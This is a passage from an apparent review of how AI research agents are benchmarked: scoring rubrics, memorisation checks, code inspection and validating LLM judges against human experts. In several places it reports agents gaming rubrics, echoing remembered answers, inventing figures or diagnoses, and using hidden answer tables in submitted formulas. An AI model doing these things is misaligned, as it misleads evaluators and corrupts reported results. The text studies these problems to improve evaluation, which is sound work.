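The yield bonus gives 4 points for the first distinct claim with a quality of at least 40, and 2 points for each of the next three. The reference bonus gives 5 points for each of two hidden findings from the original study that the report fully covers, or 2.5 for each it partly covers. The report loses 5 points for each claim whose direction clearly contradicts the agent's own results or a recalculation, up to 10 points in total.

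Suppose an agent's two best claims have qualities of 60 and 40. They contribute 36 and 8 points, and because both reach the threshold of 40, they also earn a yield bonus of 6. The report earns 2.5 points for partly covering one hidden finding and loses 5 because a third claim gets the direction of an effect wrong. The total is 36 + 8 + 6 + 2.5 − 5 = 47.5.

The formula favours depth over quantity. Without a reference bonus, a single claim with a quality of 90 scores 58, while ten different claims, each with a quality of 40, together score 42. This discourages the padding that HeurekaBench's scale allows.

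#### Results

*TruthInsightBench* tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenScience and DeepSeek Harness, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so only the software around the model differed. Their average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, too close to rank them. The agents generally kept good records and reported results that matched their code, but they seldom ran the controls or alternative analyses that could have shown a claim to be wrong. The paper concludes that the agents lack scientific judgement more than coding ability. The experiment used only one mid-range model with its reasoning mode switched off, so it can't show whether stronger models have the same weakness.

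The near-zero score for generalisation is partly due to the benchmark's design. Some tasks supply only one block of data, with no natural second source to test a claim on. Five of the ten points also require evidence that the agent fixed its criteria before it saw the validation results and kept its search for a claim separate from validation. An agent working in one continuous session can't provide that evidence.

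The hidden findings affect the totals more than their small bonus suggests. The agents' two best claims contributed 43 to 45 points on average, and the bonuses, minus any penalties, added about 15. Since the yield bonus can't exceed 10, each agent must have averaged at least 4.7 of the 10 points for matching the original study. The agents evidently recovered a good part of the published findings as well as making claims of their own.

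### Good form and true claims

One *TruthInsightBench* task involves measurements with extreme spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the method used to draw a smooth curve between data points. An agent can check by trying other methods and seeing whether the spikes remain. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task, but a reader can't tell from those totals which of them, if any, mistook an artefact for a discovery.

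The rubric could give a respectable score to two artefacts. An agent could calculate each one correctly, document it well and present it as new, which would earn full marks for auditability and novelty. With no marks for anything else, each claim would have a quality of 55. The task score would be 33 + 11 + 6 = 50, only about ten points below the best agent's average. The penalty might not apply, because repeating the same calculation would produce the same artefact. A quality well above 55 is more convincing, because the agent can reach it only by running tests that might have exposed the error.

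Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, found a related problem when grading whole projects with a 17-part rubric. The models' abstracts, introductions and discussions often used the right words but conveyed little information. The models did best on parts with a clear template, such as titles. They had also seen the rubric, which included a list of banned words. GPT-5.2 earned nearly full marks for writing, partly because it avoided those words.

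An agent could learn to satisfy *TruthInsightBench*'s items in the same way, especially because the researchers intend the score as automatic feedback for agents that improve their own methods. Some of this would be welcome, because always testing for chance results is better than never doing so. But the agent might shuffle labels for every claim to collect the 3 points, even when the most likely problem is a difference in how the laboratory handled the samples.

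#### The weights

Auditability is worth 45 of the 100 points because a claim first needs support from the data. That is reasonable, but it gives nearly half the points to a dimension on which these agents were already strong. The average claim scored between 48 and 50 with the published weights, but would have scored between 35 and 38 if all six dimensions counted equally.

The researchers fixed the weights before the evaluation and found that removing both bonuses didn't change the agents' ranking. This is only weak support for the weights, since the agents were nearly tied. The unchanged ranking also doesn't help a reader decide whether a score of 60 is good.

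The novelty scores are also somewhat suspect. The judge gave the agents more than 80% of the novelty points, but a claim can count as novel by adding a new "quantitative result" to the literature. Almost any number calculated from an unusual dataset might meet that standard.

#### The judge

One model, GLM-5.1, made all of the roughly 21,000 item judgments. The researchers used a compressed version with its reasoning mode switched off, to save money and keep the marking consistent. They left comparisons with human experts and with a second judge to later work. Without them, it is unclear whether an expert would agree that a control was adequate or a claim was new. The half marks are a particular concern because agreement in ResearchRubrics fell so much when judges could award partial credit.

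Judges can be consistent without being accurate. Hughes and Alexander had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, grade the same 40 student projects three times each. Each judge's totals typically varied by less than one point out of 45, and the two ranked the projects similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores averaged 25.4 and GPT-5.2's averaged 20.3. On a 100-point scale, that gap would be about 11 points, or six times the gap between the best and worst agents on *TruthInsightBench*. A stricter judge might give all the agents much lower scores without changing their order.

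#### Recovery and discovery

*TruthInsightBench* argues that these difficulties are worth accepting because matching an answer key measures recovery of known findings rather than discovery. An agent can match a published conclusion by guessing or remembering it, with no evidence of its own, while an agent that establishes something the original researchers missed gets no credit. The paper presents its benchmark as a complement to recovery tests, which it considers legitimate for a different purpose.

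Their rubric does not measure discovery, although they are right about the limits of an answer key. A published finding has at least passed peer review, and in HeurekaBench someone has also reproduced it. The B-cell claim would be supported only by the agent's own tests and a judge's opinion of them. A high evidence score shows that the agent worked carefully, which makes the claim more likely to be true but does not confirm it.

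For this reason, reporting recovery and evidence as separate scores is better than adding them together. If an agent misses the published finding but has strong evidence for another claim, an expert should look at that claim. If the expert confirms it, the builder can add it to the reference as an optional fact, so later agents get credit for finding it and lose nothing for leaving it out.

### Checking extra claims in a simulated world

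A grader can test an unexpected claim directly when the data are artificial. *SEARCHING FOR WHAT MATTERS* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a set of 15 large tables whose variables resemble those in real datasets on subjects such as health and finance. The researchers invented a total of 351 causal relationships and generated the data from them. The agent sees only the table and the outcome it has to explain.

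Suppose an agent claims that customers are 6 percentage points more likely to leave a shop once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The grading program uses the hidden model that generated the data to simulate the outcome for 60,000 paired samples, with the number of days set below and above 47. The claim counts as correct if the effect has the stated form, direction and conditions, and the stated size is within 10% of the measured one. A correct claim raises the agent's precision even if it isn't one of the planted relationships. Recall still depends on how many planted relationships the agent found.

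The researchers' own agent, HypAgent, reached a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, compared with 0.31 and 0.39 for Claude Code on the same model. More than half of HypAgent's distinct claims therefore failed the test. For about 69% of the planted relationships it missed, HypAgent had identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

This method can't determine whether B cells rise after treatment in real patients, because nobody has the hidden model that generates real patients' data. *SEARCHING FOR WHAT MATTERS* also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and seven kinds of relationship. But simulated data would be a good way to test an evidence rubric. A builder could have a judge score agents' claims with TruthInsightBench's items, then check by simulation whether the highest-scoring claims are true more often than the rest.

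## Checking that the answer came from the data

An agent can reach a published conclusion without analysing the data. The paper may be in the model's training data, the agent may find it online, or the question may reveal the answer. General knowledge can also lead the agent to the answer. In the invented study, a model that has never seen the data could easily guess that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the share of inflammatory macrophages.

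### Closed-book baselines

The simplest check is to ask the question without supplying the data. The resulting score is a closed-book baseline. In 2024, the researchers behind *DiscoveryBench* gave three models each question and a description of the dataset, but not the dataset itself. They also ran three types of agent that could analyse the data:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 preview | Llama-3 |
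|---|---|---|---|
| Without the data | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| With the data | 15.4 to 15.5 | 13.9 to 16.3 | 11.5 to 13.5 |

The table leaves out a fourth agent, which saw its own score after each attempt and reached 22.5 with Llama-3. With the other agents, the data raised Llama-3's score by two points at most. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that Llama-3 analyzed data almost as well as GPT-4o.

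GPT-4o scored zero but refused to guess, so its score doesn't show that it had memorised nothing. A builder should tell the model to give its best guess and let it try several times. Even then, a low baseline doesn't rule out memorisation, because column names and patient groups may trigger recall of a study when a one-line question doesn't.

Models can score very low without the data when the answer is specific. In *GenoMAS*, Liu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a team of agents on 1,384 problems from the GenoTEX benchmark, which asks which genes are linked to a trait such as hypertension. The reference answer is the list of genes that a particular statistical analysis selects. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 5% without the data, compared with 60% for the team of agents and under 1% for random guessing.

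### Questions that contain their answers

The answers to DiscoveryBench's questions are easier to guess, because many of the questions already supply the context and variables. For example, one question asks how urban land use affected the invasion of introduced plants in Catalonia, so an agent only has to guess whether it increased or decreased the invasion.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on 20 biology tasks from DiscoveryBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering in one go without analysis, scored about 70 out of 100 on nine tasks, largely by echoing the question. It scored about 1.5 on the other 11. They therefore compared agents only on those 11, which they call "discovery-requiring". GenoMAS scored 29.4, and DiscoveryBench's coding agent, running on the same model, scored 8.1.

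Across all 20 tasks, the answers without analysis average about 32, which is higher than GenoMAS's score on the 11 harder tasks. If two agents both score 70 on the nine easy tasks, including those tasks also shrinks any gap between the agents' average scores by almost half.

However, the split depends on one model's failures. The researchers put a task in the harder group because the baseline failed it, so the baseline had to score badly there and would probably do somewhat better on a second attempt. Another model might guess some of the 11 correctly. It would be safer to run several models several times and fix the split before testing any agents. When a model succeeds without the data, the split also can't show whether it remembered the paper or guessed well, but either way the question is a poor test of data analysis.

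### Filtering out questions that models already know

HeurekaBench removes such questions before the test. Panigrahi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer every candidate question without the data, and dropped an open question only if both models scored above 3 out of 5 on it.

This gap matters because models differ in what they remember. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could reproduce 118 published formulas from a description of the input and output variables. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of a model's five attempts had the right structure. All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, none recalled 46, and only some recalled the other 61. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%.

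The filter also makes the comparison unfair if the models used for filtering are later tested on the remaining questions. Suppose there are 100 candidate questions, and three models can each answer 30 of them from memory. The filter uses models A and B, and removes the 20 questions that both can answer from memory. Model C can answer 12 of those 20. Of the remaining 80 questions, A and B can each answer 10 from memory, while C can answer 18. The three models were equal before the filter, but C now has an advantage of 10 percentage points.

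HeurekaBench later tested both of its filtering models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, inside the agent Biomni. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, so the filter can't explain its lead and may have reduced it. GPT-4o averaged 1.68, compared with 2.08 for GPT-OSS-120B, which wasn't used for filtering. The filter could account for some of that gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

Using models that won't be tested would avoid the problem, but someone may want to test those models later. A more lasting solution is to publish a closed-book score for every model on the final set of questions.

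### Recent papers and model cut-off dates

Using recent papers, as HeurekaBench does, only partly protects against memorisation, and the protection weakens as newer models train on more recent text. A benchmark builder can instead compare a model's scores on papers published before and after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends.

Wang and colleagues did this for FIRE-Bench. Older papers might have easier questions, so they first rated each task's difficulty by how many stages the experiment needed, how carefully it had to control for other explanations and how complex the analysis was. The table gives the average F1 for two models running in the same agent, OpenHands, with the number of tasks in brackets.

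| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cut-off | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before cut-off | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5 averages about 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones. Memorisation could explain some of this gap, but so could difficulty, since a third of the older tasks are easy, compared with one in 12 of the newer ones. Among tasks of the same difficulty, GPT-5 does much better on the older papers only for medium tasks, and does worse on them for hard tasks. The researchers conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but acknowledge that the groups are small and the dates approximate. With so few tasks, memorisation could still be adding several points to the scores.

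They also argue that an agent which has seen the paper must still write the code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. The instructions require this, but the grader reads only the conclusion, so an agent could run a weak experiment and report what it remembers. The results on one task suggest that agents didn't always do this. In the study of racial bias in medical cost predictions, Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 both scored zero in all three runs. An agent that reported the published finding from memory should have done better.

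### Restricting what the agent can look up

An agent with internet access can look up the source paper even if it doesn't remember it. Wang and colleagues didn't block access to the source papers, but they read the agents' logs and found no cases where an agent had looked up the original study. They considered a blacklist of web pages, as in PaperBench, but couldn't impose one on commercial agents such as Claude Code.

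A blacklist would also miss copies, summaries and later papers that cite the result. Blocking everything except the addresses an agent needs is safer but takes more work. FIRE-Bench agents have to query commercial models, and biology agents often use online databases. If a task requires reading the literature, the builder can limit searches to papers published before the study. None of these restrictions affects what the model learned in training.

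Answer keys can leak, just as papers can. DiscoveryBench's key is public, and *PersonaScienceBench* takes its reference answers from it. But the paper reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only about 15 out of 100 on 32 social-science and humanities tasks from DiscoveryBench. A model reciting the key would have scored far higher. The score can't be compared with earlier DiscoveryBench scores, because the agent had to work with a simulated researcher and the judge and scoring formula were different.

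### Changing the answer

Another defence is to make the remembered answer wrong. In the second half of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues add new terms to published formulas and build a simulator from each altered version. The agent chooses which inputs to try and has to work out the formula from the simulated measurements. An agent that submits the published version gets 0.5 out of 1, and only the complete altered formula gets full marks. GPT-6 averaged 0.72 and GPT-4o-mini 0.33.

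A builder could do something similar with the invented study by swapping the "before" and "after" labels for every patient. An agent that analyses the data should then report that inflammatory macrophages increase, while one that relies on memory or textbook knowledge will probably report a decrease. This works best as an occasional test, because a good agent might find the result implausible and suspect a labelling error. If the agent reports the increase and questions the labels, the judge would need to accept its answer.

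### Requiring evidence in the answer

HeurekaBench's judge marks a correct fact as only partial unless the answer backs it with numbers, statistics or cluster labels from the dataset.

Suppose an agent in the invented study answers, "Inflammatory macrophages and collagen expression decrease, while regulatory T cells and endothelial cells increase." All four facts are correct but partial, so the answer gets 2 out of 5. An answer that mentions only the macrophages, without a figure, also gets 2.

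The rule is reasonable because an agent that has analysed the data can easily include the figures, whereas a model working from memory usually doesn't have them. The benchmark is meant to test analysis, so it makes sense to give little credit for an answer that could have come from a textbook.

But the rule combines correctness and evidence in one score, so a reader who sees a 2 can't tell whether the agent was correct but brief or mostly wrong. Some of HeurekaBench's own reference answers would score badly. The one about ageing muscle names two proteins and the cell types in which they change, but gives no figures. An agent that submitted it word for word would probably get a 2. It would be better to have the judge record correctness and evidence separately, and to tell agents to include figures.

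The rule may also have weakened the filter, which removed only questions on which both models scored above 3. A model without the data has no real figures to quote, so it should rarely score above 2 under these instructions. Panigrahi and colleagues don't specify whether the filter used the same instructions. If it did, a question that both models could answer correctly from memory would normally have stayed in the benchmark.

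#### Can an agent invent the numbers?

HeurekaBench's judge receives only the agent's answer and the reference, so it can't check whether "from 18% to 7%" came from a calculation. The reference often has no figures to compare it with, so a false figure would get as much credit as a real one if the direction of the change was right.

A builder can measure this weakness by telling a model that doesn't have the data to answer with plausible, made-up statistics. If those answers score much higher than ordinary closed-book answers, the evidence rule is easy to satisfy with made-up statistics.

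A program can also check whether each number in the answer appears in the output of the agent's code, allowing for rounding. This catches numbers the agent made up while writing its conclusion, but not numbers it typed into the code and printed. A stronger check is to rerun the code and recalculate the key numbers, as *TruthInsightBench*'s evidence items require.

An agent can run a real calculation on invented data. When GenoMAS agents failed to extract patients' diagnoses from the records, they occasionally made up diagnoses and continued. Liu and colleagues describe this as rare and propose a strict check to prevent it.

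### Inspecting the work

A correct conclusion can also come from an honest but faulty analysis. One dataset that Liu and colleagues used has 14 samples from healthy livers, 22 from livers with cirrhosis and 18 from livers with a rarer disease. Both diseases cause portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver), so an analysis of that condition should compare 40 cases with 14 controls. Biomni, Claude Code and a third agent, Manus, all wrote code that treated the cirrhosis samples as controls, leaving 18 cases and 36 controls. All three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

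Suppose a gene's average activity is 10 in healthy livers, 12 in cirrhosis and 14 in the rarer disease. The correct analysis compares 12.9 in cases with 10 in controls, and the faulty one compares 14 with 11.2. Both show higher activity in portal hypertension, so a judge that reads only the conclusion would pass both. If the average in cirrhosis were 18, the faulty analysis would show lower activity in portal hypertension, with 14 in cases and 14.9 in controls.

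Reviewers can find such mistakes if the agent has to submit its code, but somebody still has to look for them. *PersonaScienceBench* requires a script or notebook with every BixBench answer and acknowledges that this doesn't prove the analysis is sound. An analysis can also run without errors and still be wrong. Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 produced results for 99% of the GenoTEX problems, but its F1 was only 47%.

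#### Intermediate results

GenoTEX also compares the table that an agent prepares for analysis with one prepared by experts:

similarity = overlap in columns × overlap in samples × average correlation of the shared values

Each overlap is the number of items in both tables divided by the number in either. GenoMAS scored 91% for gene activity but only 33% for clinical traits, such as whether a patient has the disease. When the researchers gave it expert-prepared tables, its final F1 rose from 60% to 95%. Most of its errors therefore came from preparing the data, which the final score alone wouldn't have shown. But this check requires a reference table for each dataset, and an agent that prepares the data in a different but valid way will lose marks.

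#### Reading code and logs

A judge can inspect code when there is no reference table. Huang and colleagues had a judge test each submitted formula and read its source code. The judge rejected formulas that relied on tricks such as a hidden table of answers. Such tricks affected 9.3% of tasks for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.8% for GPT-6.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace mistakes through complete logs, which often run to thousands of lines. For each wrong or missing claim, the model received the log, the original paper and the published conclusion. It identified where the error first arose, chose one of 16 error types and cited evidence from the log. The researchers then reviewed every label. They divided the work into four stages:

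- **Planning**, where an agent might choose an experiment that can't answer the question.
- **Implementation**, where the code might not match the plan.
- **Execution**, where a run might fail or stop early.
- **Conclusion**, where the agent might claim more than its results support.

Most errors came from planning and conclusions. This helps developers decide what to improve, but the method covers only claims that the grader had already marked as wrong or missing, so it would not catch a correct conclusion that rested on a faulty analysis.

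#### The cost of inspection

GenoMAS gives a rough idea of what automated code review costs, although its reviewer works during the run instead of grading afterwards. The full system cost $0.38 per GenoTEX problem, compared with $0.19 without the reviewer. The review was worth the money there, since F1 fell from 60% to 25% without it. On the 11 harder DiscoveryBench tasks, removing the reviewer made almost no difference (30.3 without it and 29.4 with it). Liu and colleagues say this is because GenoTEX agents often struggle to produce working code, whereas the DiscoveryBench tasks mainly require choosing the right analysis. An automated reviewer that is good at finding bugs may therefore miss the planning errors that are common in FIRE-Bench.

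Expert review is better suited to those errors, but too slow to use on every run. GenoMAS agents write notes about problems and label them by severity, so a reviewer can start with the most serious. An agent won't report a mistake it hasn't noticed, though, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of runs, including ones that passed. If 3 of 30 randomly sampled passing answers have no valid analysis behind them, the best estimate for all passing answers is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

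## Testing the judge against experts

A judge that misreads answers will produce wrong scores under any scoring rule. In the invented drug study, the judge might give credit for regulatory T cells that the agent never mentioned, or treat the hedged claim about collagen as missing. To find out how often this happens, a builder can have experts grade some of the same answers and compare their grades with the judge's.

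### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose answers from several agents, including good, middling and bad ones.
2. Have several experts grade each answer independently, without knowing which agent wrote it or how the judge graded it.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other.
4. Measure how well the judge agrees with the experts, using the same statistic.

Huang and colleagues followed this procedure closely in their study of scientific laws. They used judges for three scores: whether a formula meets a scientific rubric (validity), how much of a hidden formula it recovers (structure), and whether a formula written from memory matches the published one (memorisation). For each score, they drew 135 items, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the levels the judge had assigned. Five researchers with scientific training graded every item in shuffled order. They saw the same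 material as the judge, but not its grade or the model's name.

Spreading the sample over score levels ensures that it contains enough answers at the rare levels, but the sample's agreement rate then no longer describes the whole benchmark. If experts confirm 95% of the judge's fails and 70% of its passes, agreement is 82.5% in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 92.5% in a full benchmark where the judge passes only 10% of answers. The builder can calculate the full-benchmark figure from the sample by weighting the agreement rate at each score level by that level's share of the benchmark.

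It makes sense to measure agreement among the experts first, because low agreement often means the instructions are unclear. If two experts give full credit for "probably express less collagen" and a third gives none, the rubric needs a rule about hedging. After changing the rubric or the judge's prompt, the builder should test it on new answers, since a prompt adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than on others.

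### Agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a useless grader. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass or fail 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert fails | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so percentage agreement is 85%. But a program that failed every answer without reading it would agree with the expert on 90.

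Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The expert passes 10% of answers and the judge 15%. If each passed answers at random, both would pass 1.5% of answers (0.10 × 0.15) and both would fail 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85), so chance agreement is 78%. Their actual agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the program that fails everything gets 0.

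The four counts are more informative than either statistic. The judge passes 10 of the 90 answers that the expert fails and fails 5 of the 10 that the expert passes, so two-thirds of the answers it passes (10 of 15) are false accepts. The estimate of kappa is also very uncertain because the sample contains only 10 right answers. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.58.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers the expert passes, so comparing it across benchmarks is risky. If the same judge kept its two error rates on a set where the expert passed half the answers, percentage agreement would fall to 69% but kappa would rise to 0.39.

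#### Scores with more than two levels

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 instead of a 5 as badly as a 1 instead of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so being off by one point costs 1 and being off by four costs 16:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

To find the chance value, the builder pairs every score from one grader with every score from the other, and averages the squared differences.

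Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A judge that is consistently too generous can still have a perfect rank correlation with the experts.

The table compares three imaginary judges on ten answers that experts scored 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Within one point | Plain kappa | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
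|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 2 | 30% | 90% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Always one point too high | 0% | 100% | −0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but swaps the 4 with one of the 1s | 80% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The judge that always scores one point too high would rank agents correctly but overstate their scores. The third judge is right most of the time, but it gives a failing score to the best answer and a high score to one of the worst. No single statistic in the table shows all of these faults, so a builder should report at least exact agreement, weighted kappa and the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts'.

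### HeurekaBench's study

Panigrahi and colleagues tested their GPT-4o judge on 25 answers from one agent, Biomni running on GPT-OSS-120B. Eleven experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 relative to the reference. They were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers from six laboratories, with at least a year's experience of analysing single-cell data. Panigrahi and colleagues pooled the experts' scores for each answer using either the most common score or the median.

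| Judge compared with | Most common expert score | Median expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point | 92% (23 of 25) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The paper describes the kappa as "unweighted" but also mentions a quadratic penalty, so it is presumably the weighted version.

The first row's agreement within one point on 92% to 96% of the 25 answers is weak evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad, because a judge that always gives 2 could do almost as well. In another experiment, the GPT-4o judge scored this agent on all 50 open questions. It gave 30 answers a score of 2 or lower, 16 a score above 2 but no higher than 4, and four a score above 4. A constant 2 is within one point of all the low scores and none of the high ones. The 16 middle scores averaged 2.79, so at least four of them must have been 3 or lower. The always-2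 judge would therefore be within one point of the GPT-4o judge on between 68% and 92% of the questions. The experts' scores for the 25 answers may have had a different spread.

The correlation and the kappa are much better evidence, because a judge that always gives 2 would have a kappa of 0 and no correlation. The correlation of 0.90 comes from only 25 answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.96, but even 0.78 is respectable.

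The study has three other limits. All the answers came from one agent, so the judge's accuracy on agents that write differently is untested. Few of the answers were good, so the study barely tests whether the judge can tell a 4 from a 5, which matters more as agents improve. Panigrahi and colleagues also don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so readers can't tell whether a kappa of 0.85 is close to the best achievable.

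The researchers also compared GPT-4o with two other judge models, using answers from three versions of Biomni. GPT-4o's rank correlation averaged 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three judges ranked the versions in the same order. This agreement is limited evidence that GPT-4o grades accurately, because models can make the same mistakes, though low agreement would have been a warning sign.

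### Experts as the yardstick

Huang and colleagues report agreement among their experts alongside the judge's agreement with the experts' majority label:

| Score | Exact agreement, judge and majority | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa between two experts (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| Structure | 67% | 0.84 (weighted) | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) (weighted) |

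The structure score has five levels, so exact agreement can be only 67% even though the weighted kappa is 0.84. The judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of items. Because the researchers had spread the sample over the levels, a judge that gave every item the same score would have been within one level on only about three-quarters of the items.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable because all three kappas fall within the range for pairs of experts. The validity judge's kappa is at the very bottom of that range.

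The comparison also favours the judge, because a majority label is more accurate than a single expert. Suppose five experts each make the right pass-or-fail decision 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree 74.5% of the time, while the majority will be right 97% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time will agree with the majority on 78% of decisions, so it will appear to do better than the experts even though it is less accurate than any of them.

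A fairer test compares the judge with one expert at a time. Across the three scores, the kappas between the judge and individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and those between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. This comparison supports the researchers' conclusion better than the comparison with the majority.

#### When experts barely agree

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) tested a judge on a task with no reference answer. An automated system had turned research ideas into experiments and written a report on each. The judge, GPT-5.5, chose the better of two reports. The researchers also recruited 50 people online with a graduate degree and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports using the judge's criteria, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

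The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time, so 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.16. The judge predicted experts' choices better than a typical expert did, but the experts agreed so little that their rate was easy to exceed.

The experts' disagreement also limits how well any judge could have done. If five experts judge each pair and any two of them agree 58% of the time on average, a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would match only 72% to 78% of the individual experts' choices. By that standard, the judge's 68% is quite good. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, and ten pairs are too few to show much.

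The kappas in Huang and colleagues' study are far higher, probably in part because their graders had a published formula, a hidden formula or a checklist to compare each answer with. A reference answer makes grading easier for both people and models. When experts barely agree even after discussing the instructions, a better judge won't solve the problem, and the builder may need to ask a narrower question.

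### The alt-test

A builder who wants to use a judge instead of an expert needs to know whether anything would be lost by the swap. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which Calderon and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this directly. To test whether a judge could replace an expert called A:

1. For each answer that A graded, average the other experts' scores.
2. Check whether the judge's score or A's score is closer to that average. A tie counts for both.
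3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge was at least as close, and the same share for A.
4. The judge wins against A if a significance test shows that its share is higher than A's minus a small allowance, ε.

The builder repeats this for every expert. The judge's winning rate, ω, is the share of experts it wins against, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than an expert and can be worth using even if it is slightly worse. A larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.

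Suppose A graded 40 answers. The judge was at least as close as A on 26 of them (65%), and A was at least as close as the judge on 24 (60%), with ten ties counted for both. The judge did slightly better, but even with ε at 0.15 it doesn't win, because 40 answers are too few for the result to be significant (p is about 0.08). With 100 answers and the same percentages, p would be about 0.01 and the judge would win.

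#### Human-written and model-written answers

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used the alt-test on GPT-5.4-mini as a judge of German law exams. Law is far from data analysis, but the grading problem is similar because the answers are long, a reference solution exists and a defensible answer can differ from it. The judge scores each answer on ten criteria worth a total of 100 points.

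The researchers selected 45 answers to 15 exam cases. For each case, a person wrote one answer unaided, a person using a language model wrote another, and a language model wrote the third by itself. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer blind. The person who wrote each case also graded the answers to it, but the researchers kept those grades separate because that person knew the intended solution.

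The reviewers disagreed a lot, with the highest and lowest of the three scores for an answer 23.9 points apart on average. The judge's score differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points, but was not generally higher or lower. The kappa between the judge and the reviewers on whether an answer passed or failed was 0.60.

On the human-written answers, the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, won against three of the five blind reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed too, and four other models failed. Nagl and colleagues also ran the test with the case writer's grade as the reference instead of the other reviewers' average. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written answers, but its rate on model-written answers was 0.

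The second result is the relevant one for grading AI agents, and the researchers could easily have missed it if they had tested the judge only on answers by people. The judge's correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower on model-written answers (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76), which suggests that the difference is real.

But the samples are too small to establish how large it is. Each reviewer had scored between 7 and 21 of the answers in a test, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The model-written set also had half as many answers as the human-written one, which made the test harder to pass on that set. Failing the alt-test means the judge hasn't been shown to match the reviewers, but with so few answers, even a judge as good as the reviewers could fail.

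### Checking every step of the grader

Some graders work in several steps, and a test of one step doesn't validate the others. FIRE-Bench's grader first splits the agent's conclusion and the reference into claims, then decides which claims match. Wang and colleagues report that a human check of this grader on a third of the tasks gave a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. They take this as evidence that the automated scoring approximates human judgement.

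The appendix shows that the check covered only how the program splits agents' conclusions into claims. A person and the program each split the same conclusion, and people then compared the two lists of claims. Precision was 0.95, meaning that 95% of the program's claims matched one of the person's, and recall was 0.86, meaning that the program found 86% of the person's claims. Nobody tested whether the program correctly identifies which of the agent's claims the reference supports, although this step determines the score.

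Even the comparison of lists sometimes gave the program too much credit. In the run on how language models use long inputs, the researchers matched the person's claim about a slight recovery in accuracy with the program's recommendation to put key content first, because both concern where to place important content. The program therefore got perfect precision and recall, although it had left out a finding that the reference contains.

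It would be more useful to have experts grade complete conclusions against the reference, calculate an F1 from their decisions, and compare it with the program's F1 for the same answers. If the two differ, the builder can check each step to find the errors. The same applies to HeurekaBench's judge, which lists facts, labels them and turns the labels into a score. Experts should also check some of the labels, because errors can cancel out and leave the right score.

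### Grading the reference against itself

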